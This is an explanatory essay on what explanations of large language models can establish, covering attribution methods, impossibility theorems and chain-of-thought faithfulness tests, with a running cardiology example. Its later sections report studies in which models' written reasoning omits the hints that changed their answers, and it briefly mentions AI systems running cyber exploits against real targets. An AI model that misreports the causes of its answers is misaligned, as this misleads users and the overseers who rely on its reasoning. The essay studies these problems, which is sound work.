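# What explanations of large AI models can establish for the people who use them, and how those explanations are tested

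## What it means to explain a large AI model

Explainability is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a model produced a particular output. A doctor or a fact-checker who gets an answer from a model has to decide whether to act on it, and the answer alone gives them little basis for deciding. In a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes the aim as putting a model's reasoning into forms that people can interpret, so that they can judge how far to rely on it. Sun also cautions that any such explanation simplifies what happens inside the model and may be inaccurate.

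The word "explanation" covers several different things, which are easy to confuse because many of them look like a few sensible sentences about the topic. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A doctor pastes a short note into a language model. The note is headed "Cardiology clinic" and describes a 58-year-old man who smokes and has high cholesterol. His chest feels tight when he climbs stairs, and the tightness eases when he rests. His resting electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. The doctor asks whether the man has heart disease, and the model answers "Yes, probably."

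### How a language model turns text into an answer

The program first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from other tokens into every token's list. After a few layers, the numbers for "tight" can also reflect that the note is about a chest and a man climbing stairs. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

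At the end of the stack the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again to get the next one. A language model writes everything this way, including "Yes, probably" and any account of its own reasons.

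The weights are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them or more. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), represents a language model as a function *f* from text to text, with the weights θ as its parameters. Each new input produces new activations, but the weights stay the same.

Nobody chose the weights one by one. Developers write the code that does the multiplying and adding, gather the training text and set an objective, which in the main phase of training is to predict the next token. The weights start out random. The training program takes a stretch of real text, computes the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers

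L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

a quantity that is small when the model gave high probability to what came next. The program does this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training raise the probability of answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. At no point does anyone write down that chest tightness on exertion suggests narrowed coronary arteries. If the model follows some such rule, training left it there, spread across a great many weights.

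A committee that writes a printed risk chart decides how many points to add for smoking and how many for high cholesterol, so anyone who wants to know why a patient scored nine can read the chart. The developer of a language model can also print every weight, and every activation that the note produced. That printout would be a complete and exact record of how the model produced "Yes, probably", but no one could understand it without a translation.

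### How far ability has outrun understanding

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions written by subject experts and meant to be at the limit of what academics know. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a single number, and very few people could tell whether a given number is correct.

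The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors published a later journal version of the benchmark in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 8.0% on the full set, the highest among the models the organisers tested before releasing the questions. Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 64.7%, according to a summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, of the company's own test.

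The two figures come from different conditions. The organisers gave o1 a standard prompt that asked for reasoning and then a final answer. Anthropic let Mythos Preview search the web, open pages and run code; without these tools it scored 56.8%. The starting score was also low partly because the organisers rejected questions that the models of the day could answer: more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers. Developers of later models had access to the public questions. Some systems also scored higher than 8% in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in February that deep research, an OpenAI agent that gathers information over several minutes before it answers, had reached 26.6%. These facts weaken the comparison, but even without tools Mythos Preview scored about seven times as high as o1.

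Understanding has moved more slowly. Anthropic sells large AI models, and in late 2025 the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where its interpretability researchers publish, said of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can now describe parts of a model's internal activity, but some leading teams have stepped back from trying to describe all of it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme to fully understand models' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The shift means that nobody should expect full understanding soon, but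 it does not show that such understanding is impossible, because Lindsey's stated reasons are mainly about urgency.

### The kinds of explanation

The doctor who wants to know where "Yes, probably" came from could get an input attribution, which scores each part of the note by how much it contributed to the answer. In Sun's notation, it is a list a = (a_1, …, a_n), where a_i is the estimated importance of token x_i. The simplest way to compute a score is to delete part of the note and measure how much the probability of the answer drops. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 on the full note. Without the sentence about stairs, the probability falls to 0.80, so that sentence gets a score of 0.05. Without the heading "Cardiology clinic", it falls to 0.40, so the heading gets 0.45.

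Some other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that stand for each token. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour on variations of the one note. Shapley methods average the difference a word makes when it is added to many combinations of the other words. Sun points out that scores for single words miss interactions. For example, "stairs" may matter only because "tight" is there too. Whatever the method, the claim behind an input attribution is only that these parts of the input made this much difference to the output. It doesn't cover how they made that difference or whether they should have.

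A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, also known as its chain of thought. For this patient it might run: tightness on exertion that eases with rest suggests angina; smoking and cholesterol raise the risk; a normal electrocardiogram at rest does not rule the disease out; so heart disease is likely. The model generates the trace *r* from the note *x*, and then generates the answer *y* from the note and the trace together:

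r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r).

The trace is therefore part of the input to the answer and can affect it, unlike an explanation written afterwards, though it may not have done so. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain-of-thought mainly to make models perform better. Anyone who also reads the trace as an explanation is claiming that the written steps produced the answer. A trace can also leave out some of the reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

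Many commercial products show a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A model typically writes this summary, which in this case might read "Weighed symptoms and risk factors against a normal test result." A reader who takes this as the reason for the answer is assuming both that the summary matches the trace and that the trace matches what the model did. She cannot check even the first assumption without seeing the trace.

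The doctor can also ask the model, "Why do you think so?" It replies that the symptoms fit stable angina and that the patient has two major risk factors. This is a self-explanation, and it reads as the model's own reason. The model generates it as more text, using the note and its earlier answer as input, and nothing in the procedure requires it to recover the computation that produced "Yes". A model trained on medical writing has learned from many reasons that doctors give for similar diagnoses, so it can produce a good reason whether or not that reason led to its answer. Developers can have the model write the explanation first and base the answer on it, or train it to produce the two together. Sun cites work in which such coupling made explanations and answers more consistent with each other. This consistency is useful, but an explanation and an answer can agree perfectly even when both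 result from something that neither mentions.

The last kind of explanation comes from the model's activations rather than from what it writes. A researcher records the activations while the model processes the note and uses a separate tool to put them into words. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a small number of active components, which are then labelled, perhaps "chest pain" or "hospital department". A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, one that turns an activation into text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The basic claim in either case is that the model represented this information at this point. To claim that the information also drove the answer, the researcher has to change the activations, for instance by switching a component off and checking whether "Yes" becomes "No".

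### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

"Yes, probably" is a reasonable answer for this man because chest tightness that comes with effort and goes with rest is a classic sign of narrowed coronary arteries, and a normal electrocardiogram at rest does not exclude them. A cardiologist could have written this explanation before language models existed, so it does not show why the model gave that answer.

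Humanity's Last Exam distinguishes an explanation of an answer from an explanation of how a model reached it. Contributors had to submit a detailed solution with each question, so every question has an explanation of its answer that does not depend on any model. A model that answers correctly may have reached the answer another way. When a model gave a correct answer with faulty reasoning, the organisers' instructions encouraged contributors to modify the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, to make correct guesses less likely.

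An explanation can also describe the model correctly without giving good support for its answer. In the made-up case, the deletions suggest that the model relied largely on the heading. Patients with "Cardiology clinic" at the top of their notes do often have heart disease, and a model could easily learn that from its training text. "The model answered yes largely because of the heading" would then be true, but it would be a poor reason to believe that this man is ill.

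Reasoning traces and self-explanations are hard to interpret because they read both as claims about the subject and as reports of how the model reached its answer. When a model writes "The symptoms fit angina," a doctor can check the medical claim against what she knows. The sentence also implies that this judgment led to the model's answer, which her training doesn't equip her to check. She may therefore confirm the medical claim and mistakenly believe she has also confirmed how the model reached its answer.

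For a single case, the medical argument seems to be all she needs, provided it is complete and she can follow every step. Where it came from then hardly matters, just as a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. But this depends on a reader who is competent to judge the argument, and such readers are missing when a model answers questions that few people can. The argument also gives her nothing to use with the next patient.

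### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Researchers judge explanations on three properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether the explanation makes its reader better at a task, such as spotting wrong answers.

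An explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful without being either of the other two. If the heading drove the answer, the model's self-explanation about angina is only plausible. It misreports the cause and makes the doctor more confident in a "Yes" that the model might have given to almost any patient from that clinic. The full printout of activations is faithful, but it is neither convincing nor helpful. For an example of usefulness alone, suppose the model had wrongly answered "No" and explained that the patient is a young woman. That explanation is obviously absurd and may not be what drove the answer, but it is useful because it leads the doctor to reject the answer.

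Measurements also show these separations. Sun compared three forms of input attribution, which scored single words, pairs of words, and pairs of longer passages. The passage pairs did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between one measure of their faithfulness and their agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. In a second study, which used artificial test settings, word scores that did well on faithfulness still did not reliably indicate whether a model had used the documents it was given. Both results concern particular tasks, but they are enough to rule out treating a good score on one property as evidence of another.

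The properties also differ in how hard they are to measure. For plausibility, researchers can ask readers. For usefulness, they can give people a task and compare how well they do with the explanation and without it. Faithfulness has no such direct test, because, as Sun observes, nobody can watch the model's decision process and compare. Researchers fall back on proxies. Two common ones for input attribution work by deletion. With *h* for the highlighted words and *x* for the whole note,

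comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without h)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | h alone).

A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness value, because removing the basis for an answer should weaken it, and a low sufficiency value, because the basis alone should support the answer. For the heading, comprehensiveness is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. If the heading alone still gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75, sufficiency is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. Both values fit the suspicion that the heading mattered most, but they don't prove it. A note with parts removed is unlike ordinary text, and that may account for some of the drop.

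### What a user may want established

When the doctor asks for an explanation, she could be after any of several things.

| Aim | The question in the heart case | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led the model to answer "Yes"? | Changing the suspected cause, with the rest held fixed, and checking whether the answer changes |
| Behaviour in similar cases | Would the model answer "Yes" if the same note came from a family doctor? | Predicting its answers to new notes, then running them |
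| Correctness | Does this man have heart disease? | Imaging of his coronary arteries |
| Safety of relying on the model | Should the clinic act on answers like this one? | The model's record on many such patients, the harm its errors do, and how often doctors catch them |

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. Even if the doctor learns for certain that the heading caused the "Yes", the man may still be ill. If imaging confirms that he is ill, the model may still give the wrong answer for the next patient, whose note has no heading. Even a correct explanation of this answer may not predict the model's answers in similar cases, because without the heading the model might use the symptoms and still answer "Yes".

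The doctor also can't establish whether an answer is correct by asking the model how sure it is. Humanity's Last Exam had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100%. When a well-calibrated model states 50%, it is right half the time. The exam's measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where zero is perfect, was 83% for o1 and 50% for the later GPT-5. Those questions were unusually hard, and a model's stated confidence may be more accurate on routine cardiology. Still, the doctor needs outside evidence of how reliable a "probably" in the model's answer is, because the model generates that word along with the rest of the answer.

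People disagree most about whether explanations matter when the concern is safety. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials support them, and one could treat a model the same way, by testing it on enough patients, counting the errors and leaving the question of cause to researchers. The case for this is strong when the task is narrow and there is a steady stream of similar patients. It weakens as new cases differ more from those in the trial, because a record of results doesn't show which features of the old cases the good results depended on. For example, a model that relies on the heading of a clinic's form will look excellent until someone changes the form. The case is weaker still when the model takes actions as well as answering questions. Lindsey writes that investigations into unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems, including cyber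 exploits against real targets, often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and a count of past successes cannot show that.

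## What can be proved about the limits of explanation

Some limits on explanation are mathematical, so better software will not remove them. The best understood of these limits apply to input attribution, especially to Shapley values, which are the basis of the popular method SHAP.

### What a Shapley score leaves out

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. Start with every input at a baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output moves when input i's turn comes. The Shapley value of input i is that movement averaged over all possible orders:

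φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two made-up models decide whether to refer a patient to a cardiologist (1) or not (0). Each has two yes/no inputs, whether the patient smokes and whether he has high cholesterol. The strict model refers only patients with both risk factors, while the lenient model refers anyone with at least one. The decision to be explained is for a patient with both, and the baseline is a patient with neither.

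| Inputs set to "yes" | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 0 | 1 |
| Cholesterol only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs allow two orders, each with weight ½, so the scores for smoking are

strict: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

lenient: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

Cholesterol also has a score of 0.5 for each model. Yet if the patient's cholesterol came down, the strict model would stop referring him, while the lenient model would still refer him. A user who sees only the scores cannot tell whether lower cholesterol would change the referral.

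The calculation is correct. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an input that does not differ from its baseline gets zero, and an input that contributes at least as much to one model as to another, in every combination of inputs, does not get a lower score in the first. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores are unique only once somebody has chosen the value function v, and the choice matters. Suppose the baseline is an average over a population in which half the people smoke and half, independently, have high cholesterol. Each input then scores 0.375 in the strict model and 0.125 in the lenient one, so a user who knew that her model was one of these two could tell which it was.

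Exact scores also take a lot of computation, because the sum covers every subset of the inputs. A note of a hundred words has more than 10^30 subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. Practical software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

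### Predicting behaviour from attributions

The better baseline helped because there were only two possible models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that no ordinary choice of baseline is enough with a realistic range of models. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

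A model with a single input, the patient's age, shows the difficulty. If the model gives a 58-year-old a risk of 0.6 and its average over the baseline patients is 0.5, completeness requires the score for age to be 0.1. With the risk at 58 fixed at 0.6, the curve around that age could rise, fall or stay flat, and the score would still be 0.1 as long as the values at distant ages kept the average at 0.5. The construction takes more work with many inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

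So suppose a user must judge from the scores alone whether raising an input would raise the output or lower it. Let *a* be her chance of being right when the truth is "raise" and *b* her chance when the truth is "lower", each taken for the model on which she does worst. The theorem is that

a + b ≤ 1,

and someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets exactly 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the possible models include any shape near the input, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that moderately sized neural networks meet. The authors expect the same proof to work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem does not strictly cover deleting a word. For that case,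 the strict and lenient models already show that equal scores can result from different behaviour.

The model on which a method does worst may be nothing like the user's model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small neural networks on five tables of data, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and on three sets of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method beat guessing by much on the images. None of these networks was a language model, but the results show that the methods can also fail on models that weren't designed to make them fail.

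Their remedy is to define exactly what the user wants to know, then run the model many times to find the answer. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input does, and the user wants to know whether moving one input by up to 0.05 can change the output by more than 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such a sensitivity 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the question has to be narrow.

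The other way to overcome this limit is to know more about the model beforehand. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone does not. They proved that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees (chains of yes/no questions about the inputs) of unlimited depth, however many explanations the user collects, as long as the number is finite. The explanations become informative once the user knows a limit on the depth.

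Counterfactuals have the same problem. From a changed input that gets a different answer, by itself, the user learns about one point and nothing about its neighbours. She learns much more from the *closest* input with a different answer, because every nearer input must get the original answer, but practical search programs don't guarantee that they have found the closest one. Günther and colleagues say their results don't make such explanations useless, because a hint that is sometimes wrong can still help a programmer find a bug. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave language models to later work.

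A user may also want to learn about the disease itself, but the scores can mislead when symptoms are related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers inputs that are correlated and matter equally. For any model that ranks one of them higher, there is an equally accurate model that reverses the ranking. In a simulation with two such inputs, the order flipped about half the time. The ranking may describe the model correctly, but it is not evidence that one symptom matters more than the other.

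### Several mechanisms for one network

A researcher who can inspect a model's internals can look for the procedure the network carries out and the neurons that carry out each step, so she doesn't have to rely on scores. But the evidence she finds may fit several conflicting accounts of the mechanism, which is known as the problem of identifiability.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is "yes" and that not both are. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and accept either.

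The researchers first listed every part of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logical steps to its neurons, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. They also started from two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that could carry out each intermediate step. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as expected under the procedure. Both procedures had perfect matches, 159 in total.

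Larger networks had more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but only up to four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks and do far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues admit that the problem might not arise in large models, but they think anyone who believes this has to show why.

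To compare a network with a procedure, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the procedure's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any procedure. They also got perfect matching scores from language models with random weights, on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Those models couldn't do the task, so the scores must have come from the map.

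Sutter and colleagues observe that the problem goes away if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which most published work does. This restriction assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a step of a procedure in a non-linear form. This supports the assumption only mildly, since researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

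Another reply is that nobody should expect a unique account. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that descriptions at different levels of detail will differ, just as a summary of a journey differs from a list of turns. That's true, but Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the method of simplification fixed, so their accounts conflict in a way that a summary and a list don't. They suggest a more practical defence, that an account may be good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. This defence works for a user who wants predictions within the tested range, but not for one who wants to know what caused the answer, because the accounts disagree about the cause.

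### Rudin's argument and language models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions that deeply affect people's lives should be made with models people can read, not with black boxes and explanations of them. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, people could use it instead. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't rely on it in any particular case.

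Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin also reports that three short rules using age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

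The advice to use a simple model instead of a complex one does not carry over to language models in general, because no simple model exists that can replace a large language model. Rudin made her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she explained that loan defaults, re-arrests and many health outcomes are so noisy that the data cannot distinguish a complex model from a simple one, so some simple model does about as well. The validity of a mathematical proof isn't noisy in this way, and nobody has written a short set of rules that can write a valid proof on request.

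*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The rule may still apply to particular uses of a large AI model. For example, a clinic that wants a language model to estimate the risk of heart disease from age, smoking and cholesterol is in much the same position as a court that uses risk scores, and a printed chart might serve it just as well.

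The other half of Rudin's argument, that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, carries over better. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a formal version: any explanation shorter than the shortest possible description of the model has some error. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a related result that covers language models, random outputs included. Leaving out small terms, it is

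−log Q(y | x) + length(e) ≥ C(y | x).

Suppose an explanation e is complete enough for a program to recover all the model's output probabilities for an input x. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the desired output y, and C(y | x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x, then −log₂ Q(y | x) + |e| ≥ C(y | x), up to a constant, where |e| is the length of the explanation in bits. On a complex task, C(y | x) is large. A good model makes −log₂ Q(y | x) small, so the explanation has to be long. If the task is complex enough, the explanation is too long for a person to take in.

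The theorem barely restricts explanations of the model's answer to the doctor's question. A program that prints "Yes, probably" is very short, so the right-hand side is tiny and a short explanation can be completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense. A list of the possible answers with their probabilities would qualify, since it reproduces the model's behaviour on this note perfectly, but it gives no reason for that behaviour. Complete agreement with the outputs is therefore impractical for long, complex answers and of little use for short ones.

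The argument does not apply to explanations that are not copies of the model. "Without the heading, the probability of 'Yes' falls from 0.85 to 0.40" can be exactly true, even though it couldn't replace the model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares approximate copies with idealised models in science, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. This comparison answers the objection that an imperfect copy can explain nothing, but it is less reassuring for a doctor treating one patient. An engineer who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters, whereas a doctor using a copy that matches a black box in 90% of cases has no similar way of knowing when the copy is wrong.

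### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

If perfect faithfulness is out of reach, researchers need to measure how close an explanation comes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reviewed the tests in use for language-processing models and found three assumptions behind them:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method therefore fails if it explains two models differently although they always decide alike.
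- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanations differ for near-identical cases with the same answer.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Tests that delete the highlighted words rest on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them, and two of them have counterexamples. At least two different procedures compute "exclusive or" with identical outputs, which contradicts the model assumption. The strict referral model contradicts the linearity assumption, because smoking contributes nothing in that model unless cholesterol is also high. Tests built on the assumptions can still expose bad explanations, but passing them proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg also apply their standard to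 Rudin's alternative, so somebody has to check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". For example, researchers treated a model's attention operation as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that all three assumptions fail for language models that explain themselves. They object to the model assumption because the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, when run twice on the same input. A single matching or differing answer is therefore poor evidence about whether two models reason alike.

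This objection is valid for tests that run the model only once. If the answers vary because tokens are chosen at random, researchers can meet the objection by comparing the probabilities of answers instead of single answers. This does not solve the "exclusive or" problem, which seems more serious. The other problems that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise are harder to fix. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. Models also continue to name a text's sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses it, so a deletion test may measure what the model guesses from a damaged text.

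Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than judging it faithful or unfaithful. Suzuki and Wang list partial faithfulness as an open problem, since their theorem covers only complete faithfulness. Nobody has yet proved how much a short explanation of a language model must get wrong, or whether the errors would affect cases that matter to a user.

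### What the theorems leave open

Most of these results concern what a general method can guarantee across a large class of possible models. The doctor has one model and may have one question, such as whether the heading "Cardiology clinic" affects its answers on the notes her clinic receives. She could pick 300 of these notes at random and run each with and without the heading, with the random choice of tokens switched off. If no answer changed, she could be 95% confident that the heading changes fewer than about 1% of answers on notes of that kind. None of these theorems rules out such a test, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

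The result would hold only for that model and for notes like those, and a new version of the model would need a new test. She also wouldn't learn from it whether the answers are right. The theorems also don't establish whether the reasoning a model writes out before an answer played any part in producing that answer. Researchers have to find that out by changing the written reasoning and seeing what the model does.

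## Testing whether a model's written reasoning drove its answer

Researchers test whether written reasoning drove an answer mainly in two ways. They add something to the question that shifts the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or they alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The results matter because many researchers already treat written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built on models' written reasoning also presented it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

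### The hint test

Suppose the doctor rewrites her question about the man with chest tightness as multiple choice, and the model picks (A), stable angina. A researcher asks the same question but adds a sentence stating a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is (C), acid reflux, and the model picks (C). Nothing else in the question changed, so the professor's opinion very probably caused the switch. The researcher then reads the trace. If it contains an argument that a normal electrocardiogram makes a heart problem less likely, but no mention of the professor, it has left out the cause of the answer.

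The researcher does this for many questions, keeps the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, and calculates

mention rate = (switches whose trace mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option).

If 80 of 300 answers switch and 20 of those 80 traces mention the hint, the rate is 25%. The other 220 cases don't count because the model either didn't follow the professor's suggestion or would have picked (C) anyway, so there was no influence for the trace to mention.

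*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. One of its hints was to put the correct answer in the same position in every worked example before the question. Models' answers shifted towards that position, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions, where users are least able to check the answer themselves.

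A low mention rate shows that traces leave out real causes. A high rate is weaker evidence that traces are complete, because it covers only the planted sentence. Traces that always mention the professor may still omit the influence of the heading "Cardiology clinic".

The measured rate at which models mention a hint also depends on how mentions are identified. In the tests of open-weight models that *Lie to Me* (2026) reports, the overall rate was 69.7% when one language model judged the reasoning, and 82.6% when keyword patterns and a different model were used. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points, so small differences between published rates mean little.

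The same tests showed a much larger gap between models' reasoning traces and their final answers. Three of the models mentioned the hint in 93% to 98% of their traces but in only 0% to 5% of their final answers. A user who sees only these models' final answers would hardly ever learn about the hint.

### Altering the reasoning

Unlike hint tests, which leave the model's written reasoning unchanged, the experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) altered that reasoning in four ways and had the model answer from the altered version.

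| Change | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error, such as "tightness that eases with rest suggests a pulled muscle", and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with dots | The answer stays the same |
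| Paraphrasing | Rewords the trace but keeps its meaning | The answer changes |

The first three changes remove or damage the content, so an answer that depended on the content should change. Paraphrasing keeps the content, so a changed answer suggests that something other than the meaning affected it.

Larger models did not do better on this measure. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in the family of models Lanham and colleagues tested, one with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace more than smaller and larger ones did. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a large model may be able to answer confidently without a trace. If so, the measure partly reflects how easy the questions are for the model.

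The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects to the whole design with a thought experiment. Someone asks you which language most people in Paris speak. A machine takes over your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and hands back control just before the last word of your answer. If you then say "French", you have told the truth, but the experiment would count your reasoning as unfaithful because your answer did not follow from it. This is a good objection to inserting mistakes that a model can recognise. It has less force against cutting a trace short, which adds nothing false. But if the answer stays the same after the cut, that shows only that the model did not need the missing steps. The trace may still accurately record what the model worked out before it began to write.

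The result also depends on how the researcher inserts the altered text. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) compares two methods on two medical models that read images. The first method puts the altered reasoning in a new prompt, which tests whether the model accepts a claim. The second makes it the start of the model's own trace, which tests whether the model uses what it has already written. Both models followed the altered text more often with the second method, by 39.8 percentage points for one model and 4.9 for the other. Researchers therefore can't substitute a result from one method for a result from the other.

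The largest of these studies in medicine, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), suggests that traces often contribute little. It covers 14 models and four sets of medical questions, and corrupting the reasoning left accuracy about the same. But models that reasoned first did no better than models that answered directly, so they evidently did not need a trace for these questions, which would explain why damaging it had little effect.

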